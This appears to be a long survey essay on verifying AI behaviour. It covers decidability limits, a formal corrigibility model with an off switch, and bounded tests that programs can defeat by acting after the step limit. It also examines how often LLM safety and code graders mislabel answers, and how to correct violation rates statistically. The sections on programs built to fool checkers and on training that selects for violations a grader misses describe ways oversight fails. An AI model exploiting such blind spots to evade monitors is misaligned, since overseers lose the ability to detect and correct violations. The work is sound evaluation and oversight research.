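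Agents that run in a loop need an additional limit, such as a step counter that forces them into a final state. Melo and colleagues argue that halting makes alignment decidable, so a computer could in principle check it, but they stress that halting doesn't make a system aligned.

A guarantee that a program halts on every input makes a claim about all its inputs decidable only if the size of the input is also limited. Pérez-Acle gives a program that takes a number n, runs a machine M on an input w for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program halts for every n, but it outputs 0 for every n exactly when M never halts on w. No procedure can therefore decide, for all such programs, whether the output is always 0.

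Today's language models meet both conditions, so the remaining difficulty is the amount of computation. Melo and colleagues suggest that designers aim for something like 2⁸⁰ steps instead of 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. At a billion steps a second, 2⁸⁰ steps would still take 38 million years.

### An agent that waits for approval

Another approach is to prove something about what an agent would do if it had a particular goal. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) does this for corrigibility, which roughly means that an agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi models this as a game in which the agent can act at once, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. If it waits, a human either approves the action or switches the agent off.

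The agent's goal is a weighted sum of five scores. In order of weight, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that the task can't outweigh the safety scores. Suppose they are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. Acting without approval changes the first score from +1 to −1, which lowers the total by 20 points. If waiting leaves the switch working, acting could gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points on the other three scores, so the agent waits.

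Nayebi proves that every policy that maximises this sum in a single round waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and says only true things. The agent's messages come from a small logical language whose sentences are true or false of the game, so "true" has a formal definition. The result doesn't guarantee that the agent is useful, since a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good. To guarantee usefulness, Nayebi adds assumptions, including that the human switches the agent off whenever its proposed action looks worse than doing nothing.

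A further theorem covers many rounds and agents that have learned the scores imperfectly. Its conditions are much harder to meet than they look. Let γ be the discount factor, meaning that a reward one round later counts γ times as much as a reward now, and let α₄ be the fourth weight. One condition is

Δ₃ > 2γB/(1 − γ)

where Δ₃ is a safety margin smaller than α₄, and B is the largest total score in a round. B is more than 4α₄, because the first three weights are all larger than the fourth. The condition therefore requires α₄ > 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), which means that γ must be below 1/9. An agent that plans ahead typically has a discount factor close to 1.

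The theorem's limit on the probability of failure is proportional to the agent's error, but it also contains the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹

for T rounds. With γ at 1/9 and ten rounds, this is about 436 million, and a smaller γ makes it larger. The limit on the probability of failure is then below 100% only if the error is less than a 400-millionth of α₄. The theorem is valid, but it offers almost no assurance about a learned agent that works for more than a few rounds.

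Nayebi also proves that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, for example one that an attacker has altered, will ever break these rules. He proposes checking only a limited number of steps instead, and claims that a fast randomised algorithm can decide whether the probability of a violation within those steps is exactly zero. This can't be right in general unless such algorithms can also solve every 3-SAT puzzle, which few researchers expect. An agent could guess a random solution to a puzzle and misbehave only if the guess is correct. The probability of a violation is then zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution. If the puzzle has 50 variables and one solution, the probability is about one in 10¹⁵, which no feasible number of trial runs could distinguish from zero. Trial runs can only put an upper limit on the probability, as the rule of three does.

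None of this yet applies to a trained language model, because nobody has shown that one maximises these five scores, even approximately. In the 2025 version of the paper, Nayebi calls the framework "implementable" and suggests measurable stand-ins for the scores, such as using accuracy on factual questions to measure truthfulness. In the version published at a workshop of the 2026 AAAI conference, Nayebi is more cautious and writes that the results "do not constitute a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

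A commenter on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, a summary of the work, objected that such an agent might attend only to its first priority, since even a tiny expected gain there would outweigh everything else. Nayebi replied that the safety scores measure only the current step, so the agent can satisfy them fully each round and then turn to its task. The commenter accepted this but said the challenge was getting an actual AI to be short-sighted about exactly these scores.

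### Short tests on random programs

The proofs show that a bounded test can fail, but not how often. Pérez-Acle measured the failure rate on 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated computer, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. The instructions can copy and change numbers, jump to another line, publish a value, open the safe or return an answer. Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, meaning they open the safe at some point.

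The test runs each program for a fixed number of steps and approves it if the safe is still closed. At the shortest length, 8 steps were enough to catch every unsafe program. The results at the greatest length were worse:

| Steps in the test | Unsafe 24-instruction programs that it approves |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |

A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs across all lengths, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Half of the unsafe programs opened the safe within the first few steps, and the slowest took 123.

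These error rates exclude the programs whose true label Pérez-Acle couldn't establish. Excluding them was the right way to avoid guessing, but it may make the test look more accurate than it is, because programs that open the safe only after a very long run are hard to label, and a short test would miss them.

A program can be written to open the safe after any fixed step limit, not just 128. One of Pérez-Acle's designed programs counts down from a number d and then opens the safe at step 2d + 3, which is step 129 when d = 63. Random programs rarely contain such a delay, but it is easy to write one deliberately.

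Running the test for more steps didn't reduce one kind of error. To check confidentiality, the test runs a program once with each of two secrets and compares what the two runs have published. From 64 steps upwards, it wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on their length. It wrongly rejected 5,433 programs after 1,024 steps and 5,434 after 4,096. All of these programs publish the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds, so one run has always published more than the other when the test stops.

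Pérez-Acle also ran the Goldbach program from the earlier section. It passed every test up to a million steps, having checked all the even numbers up to 2,000,004. For comparison, a program that opens the safe when it finds a square of at least one million failed at step 1,001.

### What simple separators leave out

Pérez-Acle tested separators on complete sets of tiny machines, each with a few internal states and fixed rules for moving between them. Of the 2,744 possible machines with three states, 1,850 never open the safe. A simple separator admits a machine only if none of its states contains the instruction to open the safe. Similar separators for the other rules admit machines that never publish anything, or that have no loops.

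| Rule | Permitted three-state machines admitted | Permitted five-state machines admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Never opens the safe | 71.9% | 47.3% |
| Keeps the secret | 35.3% | 10.9% |
| Always answers | 100% | 100% |

None of these separators admitted a forbidden machine. The first becomes less useful as machines grow because a larger machine is more likely to contain an instruction it never reaches. The losses come from the separators' simplicity, since a program that traces the possible moves could classify all of these machines exactly.

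A larger test covered all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a restricted version of the language, and the result was better. Sound methods that could abstain cleared or rejected 98.2% of the programs under the safety rule and were never wrong. Under the confidentiality rule, they cleared or rejected only 42.6% of the programs with known labels.

### Programs written to defeat the checker

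For the adversarial case, Pérez-Acle generated a program against each of eight gatekeepers, using the construction from the proof of the budget theorem. Each program does the opposite of its gatekeeper's verdict. Pérez-Acle ran each pair with eight budgets, from 8 to 1,024 steps.

The gatekeeper that simulated the program for the whole budget was right all eight times. The other seven gatekeepers were wrong every time. One of them simulated the program for only half the budget, which left the program time to open the safe after receiving the verdict. Others searched the code for the forbidden instruction, judged the program by its length or flipped a coin. The coin flip failed because the experiments use fixed random seeds, so a program that runs the gatekeeper can get the same flip. A gatekeeper whose flip the program couldn't predict would be right about half the time.

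The programs needed only a few hundred characters of code, whatever the budget. In a separate experiment with four sound checkers, Pérez-Acle built a safe program for each one that the checker could never clear. The checkers were 64 to 409 characters long, and each program was fewer than 950 characters longer than its checker.

### Trained models are neither random nor written against the grader

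Comparing random and adversarial programs doesn't give a failure rate for AI systems. Pérez-Acle says a different mix of random programs would give different rates, and a language model's weights come from training, which is very different from drawing instructions at random.

The safety experiment also differs from testing a language model because it runs each program on one fixed input, so the only question is how long to watch. With a language model, each answer is short, and the difficulty is the number of possible prompts.

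Training against a grader can also move a model towards the adversarial case without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer generates a million random programs of 24 instructions, and 1.6% of them are unsafe. The 8-step test approves about 4,800 of these 16,000 unsafe programs, which make up only 0.5% of all the programs that pass. Suppose also that the safe contains money, and the developer keeps the 100 approved programs that bring in the most. If opening the safe is the best way to get money, all 100 will be unsafe programs that the test missed.

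The developer selected those programs for a result that the forbidden act produces, and the test removed only the ones it could catch. Nobody wrote them to deceive the test, and none of them contains a copy of it. A 128-step test would have caught every violation of the kind seen in the simulation, but the same selection among longer programs could find some that first commit the forbidden act at step 129.

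## How model graders compare with human labels

The proofs show that every grader is wrong about some program, but not how often today's graders mislabel ordinary answers. Measuring that requires answers with trusted labels, which can come from people, software tests or questions with one right answer.

### Safety graders on attacked models

Safety researchers often attack a model to make it answer harmful requests, and use a grader to decide which attacks worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests such graders. The team put 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, to four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B. They used five types of attack: direct prompting, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, PAIR and Best-of-N. People then labelled 6,642 of the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. The labels record whether the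 model complied with the request, so instructions that wouldn't work still count as harmful.

The four graders were Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3, all specialised safety models. To compare them, the team cut the data down to 2,746 answers, so that half the answers for each pairing of model and attack were harmful and guessing would score 50%. The graders did little better, with an average accuracy of 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a caption.

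Accuracy depended on which model had written the answer and which attack was used. On direct prompts, HarmBench's classifier correctly labelled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 58% of Gemma-27B's. JailJudge gives each answer a score, and the chance that a random harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than a random harmless one ranged from 48% under the GCG-REINFORCE attack to 64% under GCG. This measure doesn't use a cut-off, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain the low figures.

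Accuracy also varied by topic. It averaged 70% on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, which the team released as a more reliable benchmark. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the team picked the requests using the same graders' accuracy on the same answers. A benchmark of easily judged requests also leaves out the subtle harms that a grader is most likely to miss, such as quiet propaganda.

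These errors distort the success rates that researchers report for attacks. Best-of-N collects up to 10,000 answers to each request, and researchers usually count an attack as successful if the grader flags any of them. If all 10,000 answers are harmless but the grader wrongly flags one in a thousand, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. In one of the paper's comparisons, correcting for false alarms moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate of all the attacks to the lowest.

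The paper says that 78% of its labelled answers are harmful and 22% are harmless, but it counts 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones, so the percentages are swapped. The counts are consistent with the paper's remark that there are fewer answers at the higher levels of harm.

The study's main limit is that people labelled only answers that a fifth grading model, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This saved money, since most attacks fail and most answers are refusals, but the study therefore didn't measure the graders' overall accuracy. If 9,000 of 10,000 answers are refusals that a grader labels correctly, and it guesses on the rest, its overall accuracy is about 95%. The harmless answers in the sample are the misleading ones, because StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged each of them. The sample also contains none of the harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, so the study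 can't show how many violations go unnoticed.

The coin flip in the title therefore describes how well these graders recheck answers that another grader flagged. That is still a serious failing, because flagged answers determine whether an attack counts as a success. But the team did not test any current frontier model as a grader.

Using several graders didn't help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes. One grader was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on answers that the other three had all misjudged. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have stayed at 54%. Panels of stronger models can have the same problem. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which tests graders on written-out reasoning, a panel of five large models scored 84.4 out of 100, against 83.9 for its best member alone. Panels of open models gained more.

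### Changes of wording and changes of meaning

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies social scientists' distinction between reliability and validity to model graders. A grader is reliable if it gives the same result when somebody repeats the measurement, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid.

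In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a two-part test of validity. A grader should keep its verdict when an edit changes only the wording, and change it when a small edit alters the meaning in a way that matters. Earlier studies focused on the first part, which a grader can pass perfectly by giving every text the same verdict.

The graders had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. For example, an edit could widen the claim "this drug may lower blood pressure in older patients" to all patients, or make it firmer by deleting "may". Three people read each of 478 edited pairs without knowing which version was the original, and an edit was included in the test only if most of them agreed that it had its intended effect.

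Chen and colleagues tested seven small, cheap models as graders and set each one's cut-off so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless rewordings. On average, the graders kept their verdict on 94.5% of these rewordings, but they changed it for only 31.9% of the changes in meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best on the changes in meaning, with 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, with 9.3%.

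All seven graders detected when a claim had been made broader more often than when it had been made more certain, by 38.3% to 26.2% on average. Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21% of the time. A grader with the same weakness would have trouble with a coding agent's reports, where "the tests should pass" means something very different from "the tests pass". But nobody has shown that the result applies to such reports or to larger models. Coarse scoring may also explain some of the missed changes, because a grader can lower its score slightly without crossing the cut-off.

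Chen and colleagues also examined the benchmarks used to check graders. They trained simple predictors to pick which of two answers a benchmark labels as better, using only features such as length, punctuation and formatting. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Benchmark | Labels reproduced from surface form alone |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
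| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

RewardBench was designed to stop graders from succeeding just by choosing longer answers, but it overcorrected, and choosing the shorter answer is now right 59.7% of the time. MT-Bench reported early on that GPT-4 agreed with human voters on 85% of first-turn answers. That agreement looks less impressive if a program that can't understand the answers reproduces about two thirds of the votes. The voters may have preferred longer answers, though, and Chen and colleagues couldn't tell whether that or a flaw in the benchmark explained the result.

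Raw agreement includes agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for this, is 0 when two raters agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders and found that on MT-Bench, kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points below raw agreement. Two graders that companies use in production were highly consistent when they repeated a comparison, but the order of the two answers strongly affected their verdicts.

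Some measures of reliability show almost nothing about the grader because they mainly reflect the set of answers being graded. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten claims, then calculated a coefficient that examiners use to see whether the items on a test rank people consistently. It was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free labels. In simulation, Zhu raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers vary more in quality, with the grader's error rate held fixed.

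### Hard questions with checkable answers

Human labels are a poor standard when the questions are too hard for the people labelling them. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses exam questions, puzzles, mathematics and programming problems with answers that a machine can check. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers built 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. A grader sees each pair twice, once in each order, and gets no credit if it picks a different answer the second time.

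GPT-4o scored 56.6% as a grader, and the best model in the study, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, scored 80.9%. A grader that guessed at random each time would pick the right answer in both orders only 25% of the time, so Tan and colleagues are a little harsh in describing GPT-4o's score as only slightly better than guessing.

Norman and colleagues ran their 21 graders, which included the frontier models of April 2026, on this benchmark and two others. Graders' ranks shifted by up to 14 places between benchmarks, so a high rank on one is weak evidence that a grader will do well on another.

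Tan and colleagues also found that models judge solutions about as well as they solve problems. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 64% and 65% at both solving and judging. On programming problems, however, Claude solved 88.1% but picked the right solution in only 64.3% of pairs. Graders should therefore improve as models do, but the work they grade will also get harder.

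Model graders already have trouble judging harder tasks. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests graders on 3,808 tasks in which an agent must call a series of software tools. On the hard tasks, without reference answers, every grader's accuracy levelled off at 77% to 82%, regardless of model size.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested current models as graders of code. The graders saw a reported bug and an agent's patch (its proposed change to the program) and had to say whether the patch fixed the bug, without being able to run anything. Li compared their verdicts with software test results for 35 coding agents on 250 bugs. The table gives the median across the agents.

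| Grader | Failed patches accepted | Working patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |

If a failed patch counts as a violation, GPT-6 Sol has a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of about 78%, which gives a Youden's J of 0.38. The other two models have a J below 0.25, although they reject fewer good patches.

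The graders did worse on stronger agents. On the same bugs, they accepted failed patches from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed patches from the weaker half. Li saw the same pattern with agents built on different software. The obvious explanation is that making an agent more capable makes its mistakes more convincing, though a correlation among existing agents doesn't prove this. The pattern is a bad sign for developers who want to use current graders on future models.

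### Graders judging their own answers

If a model grades its own answers too generously, a developer that uses its own model as the grader will get flattering results. *K-Bench* (2026), which scores answers to scientists' real requests, found a pattern like this in GPT-5.6 Sol. The model was a strict grader, but less so with its own answers. Its scores were below the average of the other two graders by 1.82 points for Claude Opus 5, 1.56 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and only 0.21 for itself. The other graders scored Claude slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, at 8.22 to 8.11, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored itself ahead of Claude, at 7.90 to 6.40. This gap doesn't show which graders are right, and the other two may have been too generous to Claude.

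Self-preference doesn't always change the result. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), small graders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each marked three models' answers to 615 questions, with one model from each company. All three graders ranked the models in the same order. Li reanalysed older verdicts on web-browsing agents and found mixed evidence of self-preference. A Claude grader accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, but a Llama grader accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often than others'.

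A model can be a poor judge of its own work even when it doesn't favour it. Tan and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, with both written by the same model. Its accuracy was 64.3% on pairs written by GPT-4o but 44.8% on pairs it had written itself. This is probably because a model that can't solve a problem consistently also can't tell which of its attempts succeeded. A preference for its own answers can't explain the drop, since Claude wrote both answers in each pair. Harder questions can't explain most of it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy was less than three points lower on Claude's pairs than on its own.

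A grader from another developer avoids the most direct form of both problems. It may still make many of the same mistakes as the evaluated model, just as the four safety graders made the same mistakes as one another.

### Where graders do well

Zhu's experiment also produced one of the better results for graders. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was wrong only 4.7% of the time when judging whether an answer contained a particular claim. Zhu had built the answers from known parts, so the labels were free of human error.

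*MA-Bench* (2026) scores models' planning briefs against detailed lists of criteria. Pairs of model graders agreed on 80.0% to 85.1% of verdicts, more often than two human experts did on the same task. The model graders may share mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate, but human labels wouldn't have been a more consistent standard here.

In both studies, the grader answered many narrow questions instead of giving one overall judgement. *AgentJudgeBench* also found that structured rubrics brought graders up to 6.5 points closer to the correct labels. Even on broad questions, graders can be useful for comparisons. Li's graders accepted many broken patches, but their ranking of the 35 agents correlated at 0.71 to 0.79 with the ranking from the software tests. A developer can use such a ranking to tell which of two very different agents is better, but not whether a particular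 patch works.

### Which errors better models could remove

Many of these errors come from a lack of skill, and better models already make fewer of them. The clearest example is Tan and colleagues' benchmark, on which GPT-4o scored 56.6% and the later o3-mini scored 80.9%.

Other grading errors come from missing information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that looked up the cost of adding a second floor to a house. It found a passage with a price range, then told the user that its sources didn't give the cost. A grader given only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. The same grader caught the error when it was also given the passage.

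Kumar and colleagues tested three graders, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, with and without the source text. Their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The worst grader with the source therefore scored 18.8 percentage points higher than the best one without it. A more capable model may know more facts, but it can't check an answer against a document it has never seen, so the developer has to supply it.

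The impossibility proofs concern everything a program might ever do, but graders in these studies only have to label one finished answer at a time. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a future grader that labels all of those answers correctly.

The theorem does matter when the answer is a program. Behaving correctly on every possible input is a semantic property, so a grader that always gives a verdict on whether a patched program does this will be wrong about some program, however good the grader gets. Whether a patch passes a given set of tests within a time limit is decidable, because anyone can run the tests. A better model, or the same model with permission to run code, could therefore reject the 40% of failed patches that GPT-6 Sol accepted.

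### Why high average agreement is not enough

Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a violation. A grader that never flags anything agrees with the human labels on 99% of the transcripts and misses every violation. Let e be the share of all verdicts that are wrong, and v the share of cases that are violations. The share of violations that the grader misses can then be anything up to

e / v

or 100% if that is smaller. With v at 1%, an error rate of 5% puts no limit at all on missed violations. To guarantee from overall accuracy alone that a grader catches at least 90% of them, its error rate would have to be 0.1% or lower.

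In Zhu's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly rejected only 0.1% of the claims that were present but accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent. Its overall error rate of 4.7% does not show this difference. If only 1% of the claims had been absent, the model would have been right 99.8% of the time and still accepted about a tenth of the absent claims.

A grader that never flags anything can be identified by its kappa of zero. But kappa is also an average over the cases in the sample, so it can hide large differences among them. GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of failed patches, depending on the coding agent, so the median of 40% is a poor predictor of its acceptance rate for another agent.

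Training can make the violations a grader misses more common. If a developer rewards a model using a grader that overlooks deleted hedges, the model isn't penalized for sounding more certain than its evidence allows. Measuring the grader's agreement with people on last year's answers can't detect this, because the change is in the new model's answers. The developer needs to measure what share of the new model's violations the grader catches, which requires labelled examples of those violations. These are hard to collect when the model seldom misbehaves.

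## Correcting a grader's errors with human labels

If a grader flags 3.5% of a model's transcripts, the model may break the rule much less often than that, or more often, because some flags are false alarms and the grader misses some violations. When people have labelled enough transcripts to measure both kinds of error, a short calculation turns the flag rate into an estimate of the true violation rate.

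### From flag rate to violation rate

Let θ be the share of transcripts that contain a violation and p the share that the grader flags. The grader flags violations at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and it flags compliant transcripts at a rate equal to 1 minus its specificity. So

p = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ)(1 − specificity)

Suppose 60 of 10,000 transcripts contain a violation, and the grader has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%. It flags 51 of the 60 violations and about 298 of the 9,940 compliant transcripts. In total, it flags about 349 transcripts, or 3.5% of the sample, almost six times the true violation rate of 0.6%.

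The raw flag rate can also be too low. If the model broke the rule in half of its transcripts, the same grader would flag only 44% of all the transcripts. For this grader, misses and false alarms cancel out when the true rate is one in six. The flag rate is too high when the true rate is below that and too low when it is above.

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

p = θ · J + (1 − specificity)

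where J is Youden's J, or sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, J is 0.82, and the corrected rate is (0.035 + 0.97 − 1)/0.82, or about 0.6%.

If J is zero, the flag rate is the same whatever the model does, so no calculation can recover θ. If J is small, the formula magnifies every error in the other figures because it divides by J. GPT-6 Sol had a J of 0.38 when grading code patches, which would multiply an error in the flag rate by about 2.6.

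### How accurately the specificity must be known

The correction is very sensitive to specificity when violations are rare. With the same 3.5% flag rate, the corrected rate is zero if specificity is 96.5% and about 1.2% if it is 97.5%, so an error of half a percentage point around 97% can reduce the estimated violation rate to zero or double it.

For m labelled compliant cases, the 95% margin of error on a specificity s is about

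1.96 · √(s(1 − s)/m)

Setting this to half a percentage point, with s at 97%, gives an m of about 4,500. Few studies have nearly that many. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether different reviewers' comments on a scientific paper were similar, and checked it on 164 labelled pairs. The model was right on 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. Its specificity was 96.8%, but with only 94 cases the 95% interval runs from about 91% to 99%. If a safety grader with the same record flagged 3.5% of transcripts, the true rate could be between zero and about 2.8%.

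With even fewer labels, the formula can give impossible answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often models recommend items that aren't in a shop's or website's catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The study kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

### Rare harms

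*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of its users' views that go to content that breaks its policies. If the true share is 0.1% and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of all flags are false alarms. Missing a tenth of the violations matters much less, because it lowers the estimate by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore writes its grading prompts to reduce false alarms first. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-alarm rate reaches roughly a tenth of the measured violation rate.

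OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures significantly. If a grader's false-alarm rate were also 0.07%, people would have to label about 270,000 compliant cases to estimate that rate to within 0.01 percentage points.

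Having people read the flagged transcripts often takes less work. In the running example, they would read all 349 and find that 51 contain real violations. Dividing 51 by the sensitivity of 85% gives 60, the correct total, without any estimate of specificity. But this requires knowing the sensitivity, which is hard to estimate because the nine violations the grader missed are scattered among 9,651 unflagged transcripts. A person reading those at random would find about one violation in every 1,100.

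### Intervals that include the labelling error

A corrected rate needs an interval that reflects the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build one from the variance

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ² · r(1 − r)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of graded transcripts, s the specificity, r the sensitivity, m₀ the number of labelled compliant cases and m₁ the number of labelled violations. The three terms account for uncertainty in the flag rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the whole expression. Lee and colleagues also adjust slightly for small samples.

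With 10,000 graded transcripts, 4,500 labelled compliant cases and 100 labelled violations, the margin in the running example is about 0.75 percentage points, so the interval runs from zero to about 1.4%. Uncertainty in sensitivity adds almost nothing to the margin, because its term contains θ², which is tiny. Uncertainty in the flag rate adds a good deal, so labelling more compliant cases would help only up to a point without also grading more transcripts.

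Lee and colleagues give a rule for splitting a fixed number of human labels between violations and compliant cases. For this grader, the rule gives about 12 compliant cases per violation. But it uses the flag rate in place of the violation rate, which works badly when most flags are false. Minimising the variance directly gives about 78 compliant cases per violation.

In the simulations, the grader wrongly rejected 10% of correct answers and accepted 30% of incorrect ones. Intervals computed from its raw scores almost never contained the true value, while intervals corrected with 200 human labels contained it about 95% of the time. Corrected intervals also contained the true value about 95% of the time on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers, but those intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

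*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, accounts for the same uncertainty by bootstrapping. This means randomly resampling the test data and the labelled cases many times and repeating the correction each time.

A team could also ignore the grader and have people label 4,600 random transcripts from the example. They would find about 28 violations, and the margin of error on the violation rate would be about 0.22 percentage points, less than a third of the margin with the grader and the correction.

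Lee and colleagues calculated when using a grader with this method is more useful than using the same human labels on a random sample. They assumed that the grader can read unlimited transcripts and that its sensitivity and specificity are equal. Unless both are above about 85%, the grader doesn't help at any violation rate. At 90%, it helps only if the violation rate is between 17% and 83%. At 99%, it helps only if the rate is between about 1% and 99%, so even a grader this accurate doesn't help with harms rarer than one in a hundred. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to help, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

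The correction has an advantage when labels already exist, because it stays unbiased even if violations are more common in the labelled set than in the transcripts under test. This holds as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. A developer can therefore fill a labelled set with known violations and reuse it.

### Starting from the human labels

Prediction-powered inference starts from a human estimate and uses the grader to refine it. An improved version, PPI++, has five steps:

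1. People label a random sample of the evaluated model's transcripts, and the grader judges the same sample.
2. The grader judges a much larger random set on its own.
3. The analyst calculates the violation rate in the human labels, which is already an unbiased estimate.
4. The analyst compares the grader's flag rates in the two sets. If the grader flagged more of the small sample, that sample probably contains more violations than usual, by chance.
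5. The analyst adjusts the human estimate by a fraction, λ, of the difference.

In symbols,

estimate = human rate + λ · (flag rate in the large set − flag rate in the small sample)

Suppose people find 8 violations in 1,000 transcripts, a rate of 0.8%. The grader flags 4.0% of those transcripts and 3.5% of another 100,000. For the grader in the running example, the best λ is about 0.145, so the estimate drops by 0.145 × 0.5 percentage points, to about 0.73%.

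The original method fixed λ at 1. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimizes the variance. This λ is closer to zero when the verdicts are less correlated with the human labels. A bad grader therefore leaves the estimate from human labels nearly unchanged, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes unstable as J approaches zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two methods and finds PPI++ more precise.

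The improvement over human labels alone can be small, though. In the running example, PPI++ reduces the variance by 12%, so 880 human labels combined with the grader's labels give about as precise an estimate as 1,000 human labels alone. PPI++ also requires human labels for the evaluated model's outputs on the same mix of inputs, so every new model needs new labels.

### Bounds on the error rates

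A developer might be confident only that a grader's specificity lies between 96.5% and 97.5%. With a 3.5% flag rate, the violation rate could then be anywhere from zero to 1.2%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines ranges like this with a small set of human labels. Its method looks for the violation rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that make the observed labels and flags most probable. It considers only error rates inside the given ranges, which stops a handful of unusual labels from producing an implausible result.

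The ranges can come from outside evidence, but Shen and colleagues calculated them from the human labels in their experiments. They used 75% intervals, so about one range in four can miss the true value. Wider ranges would miss less often but would steady the estimate less.

If the ranges are wrong, collecting more data does not remove the bias. Shen and colleagues proved this for the simpler case where the analyst fixes each error rate at a single value. They also showed that, in this case, a small mistake in the false-alarm rate matters (1 − θ)/θ times as much as an equal mistake in the sensitivity, where θ is the violation rate. When θ is 0.6%, this ratio is about 166.

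The team tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from a small model, Alpaca-7B. It reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A second version, which treats the grader's confident and unconfident verdicts separately, reduced the error by up to about 30%, mostly when human labels were scarce.

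### One set of error rates for two models

Developers often want to know whether a new model is better than the old one. They can measure a grader's error rates on the old model, for which labels already exist, and use them to correct the scores of both models, but only if the grader has the same error rates on both. The estimated difference between the models is then the difference in their flag rates divided by J, the grader's true positive rate minus its false positive rate.

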